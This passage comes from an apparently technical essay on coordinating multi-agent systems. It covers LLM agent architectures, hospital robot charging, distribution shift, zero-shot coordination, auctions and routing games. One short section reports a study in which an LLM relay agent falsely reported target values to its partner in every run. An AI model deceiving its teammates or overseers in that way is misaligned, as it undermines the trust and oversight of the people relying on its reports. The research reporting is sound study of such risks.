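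In this study, "centralised" means having an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues left blackboards out because they considered them poorly suited to messages in ordinary language, although Salemi and colleagues built one for LLM agents. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show what an orchestrator adds, but not whether agents benefit from a shared store such as a blackboard.

The team also fitted an equation that predicts scores from the model, the task and the architecture. One part of it describes how the benefit of adding agents depends on how well a single agent does. Other things being equal, the benefit is proportional to

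0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. Above this threshold, adding agents tends to make results worse. The rule held for 94% of the model and benchmark combinations in the software and terminal tests.

The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. The single agent's score remained significant by itself, but that shows only that groups also do better on tasks that one agent does well. There were also exceptions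 to the threshold. Peers improved on a single agent in the office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and an orchestrator lowered performance on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%.

Kim and colleagues also estimate how much each architecture amplifies errors. Their trace-level factor is an estimate, from records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator, which can check subagents' work before using it. The factor doesn't measure how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4% for a single agent.

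The equation predicts scores only modestly well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations not used to fit it. Yet it picked the best architecture for 87% of those configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. This is possible because predictions that are ten points too high for every architecture still rank them correctly.

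The configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% may not carry over to other work. When Kim and colleagues tried the equation on web navigation with three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid would do best with every model and score 56%. The hybrid scored between 39% and 44%, while the best group for each model, coordinated either by an orchestrator or among peers, scored between 48% and 50%. Even these models are now about a year old. A team can use the study to decide which approaches to test, but it should test them on its own tasks with its own model.

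### Between an orchestrator and peers

A designer can also leave only part of the decision-making to the agents. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied how much was left to them using a setting, d, that runs from 0 to 1. The model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the five agents stayed the same. At 0, an orchestrator receives the whole request, plans the work, chooses agents and reviews their results. At 1, the request goes to a network of peers, and whichever agent holds the work can do it, split it or pass it on.

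Between these ends, a coordinator divides the request into units and sends each one at random to the orchestrator or the peers. The units are small when d is 0.5 or lower and are larger subtasks when d is above 0.5. Within each range, a higher d sends more units to the peers. For example, half of the small units go to the peers at d = 0.25, and half of the larger ones do at d = 0.75.

Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings on five sets of questions. The agents keep experience from earlier tasks, so they tested one set, MMLU-Pro, twice, once with experience from MMLU-Pro itself and once with experience from another set, BBH.

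| Questions | Orchestrator only | Best intermediate setting | Peers only | Units sent to peers at the best intermediate setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% | Nearly all |
| AIME | 61.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, BBH experience | 66.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, own experience | 70.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% | 50% or almost none (tie) |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 73.0% | 55.4% | Almost none |
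| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% | Almost none |

An intermediate setting beat both ends in every case except BBH, five of the six. With 13 intermediate settings and two ends, an intermediate setting is likely to score best by chance alone, so the narrow wins on AIME and on MMLU-Pro with BBH experience are weak evidence for intermediate settings. On RBench-T and SMFR, however, all 13 intermediate settings beat both ends.

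The last column suggests that mixing the two methods wasn't the main cause. Several of the best settings used the orchestrator or the peers almost exclusively. On BBH, dividing the request before giving nearly all of it to the orchestrator raised accuracy from 21.7% to 75.0%. On SMFR, dividing it before giving it all to the peers raised accuracy from 4.2% to 34.4%. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the division helped, but note that the way the system carried out the work and combined the answers changed too.

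Small units also gave more consistent results. The variance between runs was 1.1 to 4.0 times as high with larger units. A larger unit leaves more choices to the agents that receive it, so a small difference early on can lead to a different answer. Each of the six cases had only two or three runs, which is too few to measure variance well, but larger units had higher variance in all of them. For a designer who wants predictability, the size of the units may matter as much as who assigns them.

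### Roles and chief executives

Giving an agent authority in a prompt may have little effect. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, described earlier, neither prescribed roles nor a chief executive made much difference, but the choice of model did.

Groups of 80 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, in 12 hours but completed few of them. Newer models completed most of the changes they proposed. The share of changes that agents merged into the common code fell as groups grew, most steeply with the two older models.

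This is weak evidence against hierarchy in general. All the games were so poor that a better organisation might not have made a visible difference, and the chief executive could not enforce assignments. At Cursor, dividing ownership among planners helped, but the software also limited what each agent could do. A designer who wants an agent to have authority should probably grant it through permissions rather than rely on a job title.

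### Five questions in order

These results support a procedure that starts with the questions that can save the most work.

| Question | What the answer decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can one agent do it? | If one agent is good enough and fast enough, use one | Experiments, mostly with older models |
| 2. How separable are the parts? | Give separate parts to different agents and keep dependent steps together | Theory and experiments |
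| 3. How costly is a wrong joint action? | Check afterwards if mistakes are cheap to undo; otherwise reserve or agree first | A simple rule with estimated inputs |
| 4. How fast do conditions change? | Decide centrally only what stays true long enough to act on | Mostly judgement |
| 5. Who owns the agents? | A single owner can impose rules; several owners must agree on them and on who enforces them | Mostly judgement |

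To answer the first question, a team can run one agent on a large enough sample of real tasks. With 20 tasks, Kim and colleagues' scores were uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so a score of 50% would not show whether an agent was above or below their threshold. Speed can justify several agents even when one is accurate enough.

The second question, whether the parts of the task are independent, has the best support. Independence makes planning easier in theory, and the contrast between financial analysis and crafting shows its effect in practice. A team can list what each part of the job reads and changes, then look for overlaps. If the parts are separable, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents in most cases, and changing the design when a specific problem arises. This is practical advice, not a measured result. Kim and colleagues found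 average success rates of 46.3% for groups with an orchestrator, 47.7% for groups of peers and 46.6% for single agents, so none of the three is best for every task.

For the third question, *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* describes a rule from STEAM, a program for coordinating teams. An agent that knows the team has reached its goal tells the others if

τ × C_mt > C_c

τ is the probability that the agents will fail to coordinate without the message, C_mt is the cost if they do, and C_c is the cost of the message. The same comparison can help a designer decide whether to require a booking, a lock or a person's approval, though the designer usually has to guess the probability. None of the experiments above varied the cost of a mistake, so they can't show how much checking is worthwhile.

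The fourth question is whether information stays true long enough to reach a decision-maker and return as an instruction. If a fact changes at random every m seconds on average, the chance that it has not changed after a delay of d seconds is e^(−d/m). When this chance is low, the agents on the spot should make the decision within fixed rules. Al-Husseini and colleagues' results suggest that occasional contact may be enough for the rest, but their agents followed optimal plans for known conditions.

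The fifth question comes last because it determines who can put the answers to the other four into effect. It also limits which evidence applies, because the Dec-POMDP gives all agents one reward and the agents in Kim's and Peng's experiments worked towards a common answer. Results from these settings do not show how agents with different owners will behave.

### The robots

The hospital needs twenty robots to move things, but one ordinary scheduling program can read all their battery levels and assign the four charging docks. So for charging, the answer to the first question is yes. Kim and colleagues' threshold doesn't apply because the program isn't a language model.

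Deliveries are mostly separable, but charging isn't, since all the robots use the same docks. The hospital could make it separable by assigning five robots to each dock. Each group would use its dock for 150 minutes in every 180, and the four groups would never need to coordinate with one another. But a broken dock would leave five robots with nowhere to charge while the other docks still had free slots. Sharing bookings among all the robots avoids this, and the hospital's network can carry them.

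The next factor is the consequence of a mistake. If there is a one in ten chance that another robot is already on its way to the same free dock, and the robot that arrives second waits 30 minutes, then skipping the reservation adds an average of three minutes of waiting, while making one takes less than a second. Reservations are also worthwhile for the lift and the narrow corridor, where a person would have to clear a deadlock.

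Each dock serves five robots every three hours, so its status changes about once every 18 minutes as robots arrive and leave. With a two-second delay, a reading is correct about 99.8% of the time, which is good enough for central scheduling. If people walking through a corridor change the path ahead every five seconds, a reading with the same delay is correct only 67% of the time, so each robot should use its own sensors to avoid them.

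If the hospital owns the whole fleet, the scheduler can assign the slots. With two contractors, neither is likely to trust a scheduler the other controls, so the hospital could run the booking board itself and have each dock supply power only to the robot with the booking. In both cases, the robots should carry a fixed timetable to use if the board fails.

### A coding project

Suppose a hospital wants to rebuild its appointments software, which has forty screens and one database. One agent completes 14 of 20 sample tasks, or 70%. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that adding agents is unlikely to raise this rate. The hospital may still need more agents for speed, because one agent would take 20 days to do the whole job and the hospital needs it in five.

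Designing the database and the interfaces to it takes two of the 20 days, and everything else depends on this work. The remaining 18 days go on the screens, which are largely separate. If one agent does the design and n agents then share the screens, the job takes

2 + 18 / n days

Six agents would finish in five days and twelve in 3.5, but no number of agents could finish in less than two. These figures exclude coordination time, which can be considerable. Across Kim and colleagues' architectures, the number of reasoning turns with n agents grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.724, so doubling a large group would more than triple the turns. The agents should therefore work from written interfaces and avoid long discussions. It would also be better for each task to cover one small screen than a large subsystem, if Peng and colleagues' result about consistency carries over to programming.

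Most mistakes in this project are easy to undo. Each agent can work on its own copy of the code, and the software can accept a change only if it passes the tests and the files it relies on haven't changed. Moving real patients' appointments to the new database is harder to reverse, so one agent should be responsible for that step and a person should approve it.

Files may change every few minutes, and an agent may spend that long on a single decision. The agents therefore need a warning when someone changes an interface they use, and they should reread the interface before submitting their work. Since the hospital owns all the agents, it can enforce these rules through permissions in the code repository.

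The team must also decide where to use its strongest model. In Kim and colleagues' web navigation tests, agents scored 42% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed the stronger Sonnet 4.5, and 37% when the roles were reversed. OpenAI's and Google's models showed the same pattern. But Cursor got good results with strong planners and cheaper workers. The hospital could try both arrangements on the first few screens before choosing one for the rest.

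## Testing the design when conditions change

The hospital's charging plan assumes that each robot needs a charge every three hours. That will eventually stop being true as batteries wear out, new wards open and suppliers change their software. Engineers often expect a central design to break when this happens and an emergent one to adapt. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a whole system may collapse if its central controller fails, whereas traffic lights that respond to local traffic can keep working when a neighbouring junction goes offline.

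This argument concerns the loss of the controller, but other failures can hurt distributed control more. *Learning to crawl* (2025) simulated a crawler with 12 suckers. When the sucker at the head failed, performance fell by 60% under fully distributed control but by less than 20% under the most robust centralised design. With central control, each sucker responded to the state of the whole body, so one failed sucker probably disrupted the others less.

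Other comparisons of central and decentralised designs also disagree. In *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025), most decentralised methods for spreading agents through an unfamiliar area did much worse than central planners. The one that kept up had explicit rules for extending coverage and staying connected. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents with local responsibility for tasks detected failures, started repairs and outperformed central designs. In both successful cases, the designers had specified what the agents were responsible for.

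### Four kinds of change

A distribution shift can affect four parts of a system, and a design may handle one kind of change well and another badly.

| What changes | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| The environment | Worn batteries need charging more often |
| The mix of tasks | An outbreak doubles the blood samples and halves the linen |
| The partners | A second contractor brings robots that learned different habits |
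| The meaning of shared data | A software update reports battery life in minutes instead of per cent |

Agents can also cause a shift themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents' actions can change their environment and create feedback loops. It also lists changes to agents' tools and outdated knowledge in their memories.

### When robots need charging more often

If each of the twenty robots needs a 30-minute charge every T hours, the average number of busy docks is

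20 × 0.5 / T = 10 / T

This gives 3.33 docks at three hours, 3.85 at 2.6 hours and 5 at two hours. The hospital has four.

Coordination matters most at 2.6 hours, when there is just enough capacity. If a dock stands empty for half an hour while a robot needs it, the fleet's spare capacity takes 3 hours and 15 minutes to make up the lost charge, compared with 45 minutes at 3 hours. At 2 hours, no method of coordination can meet the demand.

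If the hospital keeps its old rota, which gives each robot one slot every three hours, each robot must wait 150 minutes between leaving its dock and its next slot. At 2.6 hours its battery lasts only 126 minutes, so it stands idle for 24 minutes. At two hours the battery lasts 90 minutes and the robot stands idle for an hour. In both cases the docks are empty a sixth of the time, because the rota still leaves four of its 24 slots unused. No queue forms, so someone watching the docks might conclude that the rota was working.

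Robots that queue when their batteries run low do better. At 2.6 hours, groups of four that started charging half an hour apart return just after the docks become free, so no robot waits as long as trips are regular. When trips are irregular, a queue can take hours to clear. At two hours, each robot waits 30 minutes for every charge, and four robots are always in line. But the docks are always busy, so no other method could supply more charges. The main weakness of the queue is that a robot carrying a blood sample may have to wait behind one carrying linen.

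When a forecast is stale, robots choose slots that are no longer quiet. Suppose it still shows all four docks free at 9:00, and eight robots choose that time. Four of them wait half an hour, and docks may stand empty later, when those robots would otherwise have come. At two hours the docks are full whatever the forecast shows, but robots still cross the building to reach docks listed as free. A current forecast can also cause crowding if all the robots react to it, so engineers should check the age of the forecast's data before blaming the robots' response.

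| Arrangement | Average robots working, charge every 2.6 hours | Average robots working, charge every 2 hours | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 16.2 | 12 | |
| Old rota | 14 | 10 | Idle robots on the wards, empty docks |
| Queueing | Up to 16.2 | Up to 12 | Occasional queues at 2.6 hours, a permanent one at 2 |
| Stale forecast | Below 16.2 | Up to 12 | Queues when the board shows free docks |

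Waiting robots point to a coordination problem only if a dock is free. Otherwise, the hospital has too few docks for its robots. If each robot needs two hours at a dock, the hospital could withdraw four robots without losing any deliveries, because the other sixteen would keep all four docks busy. It would need at least five docks to keep all twenty robots working, and five would leave no slack.

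### A rule for rare events

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how a fixed rule can fail across a fleet. A substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without power, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its hundreds of driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also send a request to a support team to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

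According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. IoT Insider reports that Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment.

The checks worked when few cars needed them. Each car made its own driving decisions, but the cars shared a rule and a limited support team, so they got stuck together, and some blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car independently.

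Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo then announced one update for the whole fleet, to make the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The fix was simple because Waymo controlled the rule centrally, but it came too late for that weekend.

A central decision-maker also reacts late if its information is old. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) simulated a group with one generalist and four specialists. Halfway through 500 tasks, one specialist's success rate dropped from 90% to 20%. A fixed orchestrator sent 18.5% of tasks to the wrong agent, compared with 4.2% when agents chose from their own records of one another's results.

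However, the orchestrator's records were updated only once every 20 tasks, while the agents' own records were updated after every result. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of local decisions from that of fresher information. The local method did worst, at 8.3%, when a specialist's ability repeatedly rose and fell, because old results stayed in the record. Qiao suggests giving older results less weight, which would work like evaporation in the corridor marks.

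### When the work changes

Past results can mislead even if no agent has changed. In another of Qiao's simulations, one agent succeeded at 90% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and another had the reverse success rates. A system that kept a single score for each agent sent every hard task to the wrong one. Keeping separate scores for easy and hard tasks cut the error to about 1%. A hospital whose records come mostly from linen deliveries could make the same mistake when an outbreak fills the queue with blood samples.

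Emergent systems can also keep behaving the same way when demand changes. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 LLM agents in a simulated town modelled on part of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. The researchers compared runs with one tourist arriving every two hours to runs with six arriving every hour, a twelvefold difference.

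Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists. About 50% more businesses made sales, and each earned roughly three times as much. But total wages were only 3% higher, which could be due to chance. Owners repriced about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items in both conditions. Tourists' spending accounts for nearly all the extra revenue, so the agents seem to have done little differently.

Regmi and colleagues qualify this result. Menu prices were partly sticky by design, owners rarely used the command for changing them, and the researchers did not test whether reminding them would have helped. They also studied only one town, with about nine runs at each level of demand. Demand stayed constant within each run compared, so the result doesn't show how quickly agents adapt to a sudden change. The town also had no wage target, so a flat wage bill isn't necessarily a failure of coordination.

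In the same town, agents' invitations to talk failed about 95% of the time or more, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could have. In one run the agents received a clear message about this limit 3,894 times, yet they did not measurably shift to other actions. The researchers chose the limit, but the agents' persistence shows that agents may not adapt even when they have the relevant local information.

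### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

Agents that coordinate perfectly with familiar partners can fail with new ones. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term zero-shot coordination for working with a new partner without first practising together or agreeing on a strategy.

A game with ten levers illustrates how agents that train separately can fail to coordinate. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever. If they choose the same one, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score 0. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with that copy. Two agents that trained separately have probably settled on different levers, so they average only about 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they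 can both tell apart from the rest.

Other-play trains agents to find such choices. In each round of training, it randomly relabels things that are interchangeable, such as the nine levers, so that partners can't rely on a label meaning the same to both. The agents learn strategies that maximise

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the partners' strategies, and J is their joint score.

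Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints. The extra exercise in the table trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
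| Standard with extra exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with extra exercise | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so a test using only those partners would not have revealed the problem. In one failed pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as an instruction to play the second card. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a standard one.

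Separate teams can apparently use other-play without sharing code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 working versions with different technical details. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The test covered only one game, and all the agents used the same training method.

Real partners may not have that in common. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) therefore tests agents with artificial players modelled on more than 100,000 human games. Training with a wider variety of partners is a popular remedy, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that it often fails to make agents reliable with new partners.

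The clash between US and Indian driving conventions in the experiment by Hammond and colleagues is an example of the partner problem. A vision model described a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Each driving model then chose one move, such as changing lanes, and the run failed if the moves blocked the ambulance. Hammond and colleagues caution that this simple set-up may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

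Language models may coordinate better with unfamiliar partners than older trained agents do. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. But Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) that leading models still failed at much simpler games.

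In one of these games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to the second with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. If the second player guesses and is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5.

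Mixed pairs of models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to signal a cat, while GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, and in its reasoning each model described its own choice as usual or natural. More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B removed the wall, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so much less often than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical model, removing the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75% and otherwise switching the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

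Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short written principle telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions. With it, the models consistently removed the wall in the animal game. Across nine games, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have formed a useful convention as they played. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead improved results by training agents to focus on objects that all partners can see. Robots from two contractors, for example, could focus on a painted line in the corridor.

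### When the same data means something else

A change of meaning can be hard to notice because the data still looks normal. Suppose a full battery lasts 150 minutes, and the dispatcher sends a robot to charge when the board shows 20%, which is 30 minutes of battery life. After an update, the board shows minutes instead. The dispatcher now waits until a robot has 20 minutes left, so every robot sets out ten minutes late. Most readings are still below 100, so they look like valid percentages.

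Shared state spreads such an error to the whole fleet, but it also gives engineers one place to prevent it. The board can require every reading to include a unit and a format version, and reject readings whose unit or version it doesn't recognise. If each robot interprets its neighbours' messages itself, every robot needs the same check.

Language models can react to a change of wording even when the task stays the same. When Hayler and colleagues called the light's settings "red" and "blue" instead of "on" and "off", GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. Some models wrote programs that matched animals to signals in alphabetical order. This method would fail between an English and a German version, because "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze".

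Contradictory data also hurts performance. In *DecArena* (2026), agents in a ring had to pass each request to one of two neighbours. They performed substantially worse when their sources disagreed about which way to send it, even though the resources they needed were still reachable.

### Who notices, and who can change the rule

A central rule can be changed in one place, but only after someone notices that it no longer works. The old charging rota could fail unnoticed for weeks if managers watched only the docks. A robot's flat battery is immediate evidence of the failure, though the robot may be unable to fix the problem alone.

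Conventions make this especially clear. Suppose robots keep right, and each earns 1 point for passing smoothly and loses 1 for getting stuck. After a new door opens, passing smoothly on the left would earn 1.2 points. If a share p of the other robots keeps left, a robot can expect

1.2p − (1 − p) for keeping left

(1 − p) − p for keeping right

Keeping left is the better choice only if p is above 2 / 4.2, or about 48%, so at least ten of the other nineteen robots must switch before it is worthwhile for the next one. Even if every robot detected that the old convention is worse, each would still have reason to keep it.

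The hospital can detect problems locally and change the rules centrally. Robots could report unusual waits and blockages to the board, which would alert an engineer when several reports agree. The engineer could then switch the whole fleet to the left at an announced time. Each rule should also have a review date, in case it fails without producing any reports.

### A test procedure

A team can test its design in a simulator first and then, where it is safe, on a few real robots.

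1. Measure normal performance, and work out the best result still achievable after each planned change.
2. Introduce one change at a time and increase its severity. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) did this with agents that control heating and cooling. They trained in one climate, and their performance fell further as the test climates became less similar to it.
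3. Combine changes that are likely to happen together. A power cut might stop the lifts and make every robot call for help at once.
4. Compare designs using equally fresh information, and record the loss, the recovery time and the time until someone notices the problem.
5. Keep the test running long enough for slow changes to appear. In two-week runs of Regmi and colleagues' town, the agents' final wealth ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the initial one. In the only 26-week run it fell to 0.75.

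The team should set its limits before seeing the results. The table suggests what to look for.

| Change to introduce | What to measure | Result that should alter the design |
|---|---|---|
| Charging every 2.6 hours, then every 2; one dock closed; the board offline | Waiting robots and empty docks at the same moment | If both occur, recalculate the slots from current battery levels. If robots wait and all docks are full, add docks or cut deliveries |
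| Twice the blood samples and half the linen | Delay for urgent deliveries, as well as the average | If urgent delays exceed the limit, add priorities |
| Robots from other makers, and other versions of the same software | Average score with familiar partners minus the score with new ones | If the gap exceeds the normal variation between runs, replace the learned convention with a written rule |
| A renamed field; a different unit; two sources that disagree | Changes in behaviour, and whether the board rejects bad data | If a new name alters behaviour, fix the vocabulary. If the board accepts a wrong unit, add a check |

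The hospital should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model behind its agents. When Regmi and colleagues replaced one model with another in the same town, every outcome they compared changed, including median wealth, which fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy.

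## Testing the design when agents' objectives conflict

The tests so far rely on every robot's report being an honest measurement. In the earlier example, the rival firms Red and Blue each run ten robots for a fee per delivery, and the hospital owns the docks and the board, so each entry on the board is a claim by a firm that may profit from it.

### When readings become claims

Suppose the scheduler gives each free dock to the robot with the lowest reported battery. One of Red's robots has 25% left and one of Blue's has 20%, so Blue's should go first. If Red programs its robots to subtract ten points from their readings, Red's robot reports 15% and gets the dock, and Blue's waits half an hour. Once Blue notices, it can subtract more, and so can Red, until every waiting robot reports zero. The scheduler can then no longer tell which robot needs power, even though the board's data is still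 fresh and correctly formatted and its version checks still prevent lost updates.

Language models may misreport information without being told to. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones exploring a grid. One drone, the relay, knew the value of each target cell and reported the values to its partner, which couldn't check them and chose first. The relay was instructed to put the team's score first and its own second. It gave false values in all eight runs, for 56% of the targets on average. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which could lead its partner to take the poorer cell and leave the better one.

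In the paper's printed example, where the columns for true and reported values appear to be swapped, the pair still took the two best cells in every round, so the lies lost the team no points. But anyone planning from the relay's reports would have been misled about the cells' values.

The hospital can check some claims. A dock can measure a robot's battery when it plugs in, and the hospital can fine the firm if the reading doesn't match the report. If a lie is worth g to the firm and the hospital detects it with probability q, a fine F removes the motive when

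q × F > g

If a robot gains $5 by lying, a fine just above $5 is enough to deter it when the hospital checks every robot, but the fine must exceed $50 when the hospital checks one in ten. However, no instrument can measure how much a 9:00 slot is worth to Red, so the hospital needs another way to find out.

### An auction for one dock

In a second-price auction, the firms submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the slot is worth $8 to Red.

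| Red's bid | If Blue bids $5 | If Blue bids $9 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Red loses the slot and gains nothing | Red loses the slot and gains nothing |
| $8 (honest) | Red pays $5 and gains $3 | Red loses the slot and gains nothing |
| $10 | Red pays $5 and gains $3 | Red pays $9 and loses $1 |

Red can never do better than by bidding $8, because its bid decides only whether it wins, while Blue's bid sets the price. If Red bids less, it may miss a slot it could have had for less than the slot is worth, and if it bids more, it may pay more than the slot is worth.

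Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the others bid. But the bidders have to trust the auctioneer, as Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. If the hospital falsely claimed that Blue had bid $7.90, Red would pay $2.90 too much and couldn't tell.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it can check the price. But a firm that bids the slot's full value to it earns no profit if it wins, so firms have a reason to bid less. If Red bids $4.50, Blue can win with $4.75 even though the slot is worth only $5 to Blue. Trivedi and colleagues study such auctions at equilibrium, where no bidder can expect to gain by changing only its own bids. The winners then get at least 63% of the highest possible total value on average. This guarantee rises to 82% if the second-highest value is always at least half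 the average highest value.

Neither auction stops the firms from agreeing to take turns bidding zero. Auctions also rank deliveries by what they earn. If the hospital pays more for linen than for blood samples, a robot carrying linen will outbid one carrying blood, so the hospital has to pay more for medically urgent deliveries.

### What no bargaining rule can achieve

The auction works partly because the money goes to the hospital, which isn't bidding. Suppose instead that Blue already owns the 9:00 slot and Red wants to buy it. If Blue receives the payment, it has a reason to overstate what the slot is worth.

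The theorem mentioned earlier, from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), applies here. When either side might value the slot more, no trading rule can in general meet all four of these conditions: every worthwhile trade happens, both sides are honest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and the trade needs no outside money.

For example, suppose the slot's value to each firm is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. To get honest reports from both firms, the hospital could charge Red the value Blue reports and pay Blue the value Red reports, so that neither firm's report affects its own price. If the slot is worth $4 to Blue and $7 to Red, Red pays $4, Blue receives $7, and the hospital must add $3. The hospital would add an average of $1.67 per slot, which equals the average value gained from trading.

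Without that subsidy, the best rule for these values allows a trade only when the slot is worth at least $2.50 more to Red than to Blue, and it achieves 84% of the possible gain. More capable negotiating agents can't avoid this limit, because it applies to every procedure, including open conversation.

The limit depends on who owns the slot at the start. If each firm owns half of it, a rule can meet all four conditions. The loss also shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The hospital should therefore keep ownership of the slots or divide them equally, rather than give them permanently to whichever firm arrived first.

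### Honest robots in a crowded corridor

Agents can do badly even when nobody lies. In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) explains this with an example that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920. Two roads lead to the same place. The first always has a travel time of 1. The second has a travel time of x, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and has a travel time of 1.

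If a share x took the second road and the rest took the first, the average cost would be

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

The cost is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is the cost when everyone chooses selfishly divided by the lowest possible cost. Here it is 1 / (3/4) = 4/3.

In the hospital, suppose the long corridor always takes ten minutes, while the short one takes half a minute multiplied by the number of robots using it. If all twenty robots use the short corridor, each takes ten minutes, and none can save time by switching. If ten robots use each corridor, the average trip takes 7.5 minutes. Accurate travel times on the board wouldn't produce this split, because a robot in the long corridor would see that it could cut its trip from 10 minutes to 5.5 by switching.

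The result also depends on how many parties make the decisions. If each firm plans routes for all ten of its robots, each can send seven through the short corridor, and neither can then improve its own total by changing its plan. The average is 7.9 minutes, much closer to the best possible, because each firm accounts for the delays its robots cause one another and ignores only the delays they cause the other firm.

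Roughgarden gives a maximum ratio of 4/3 for any network in which delays rise linearly with traffic, if each traveller is a negligible part of that traffic. The maximum is 5/2 if travellers are equally large and each has a noticeable effect. There is no maximum when delays can rise arbitrarily steeply. If the delay on the second road were x¹⁰, selfish drivers would still all face a delay of 1, but sending 21% of them along the first road would cut the average to 0.28, so the ratio would be about 3.5. Engineers should therefore measure how quickly delays grow when a corridor is nearly full.

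Adding a shortcut can slow everyone down, a result known as Braess's paradox. In Roughgarden's example, drivers split evenly between two routes, and each trip takes 1.5 units of time. After a link with no travel time connects the midpoints of the routes, all the drivers use it to combine the two sections that are fastest when empty. Those sections become crowded, and every trip takes 2 units. A new door between two hospital corridors could have the same effect.

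A toll can correct the problem if it equals the delay that each traveller causes the others. With ten robots in the short corridor, one more would delay each of them by half a minute, or five minutes in total. If the toll for that corridor equals the value of five minutes of a robot's time, both corridors cost a firm the same when the robots split evenly. The hospital could also build more capacity. In a standard model of queueing delay with many small travellers, doubling the capacity of every link makes selfish routing at least as good as the best central plan for the old network.

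### Draining a shared reserve

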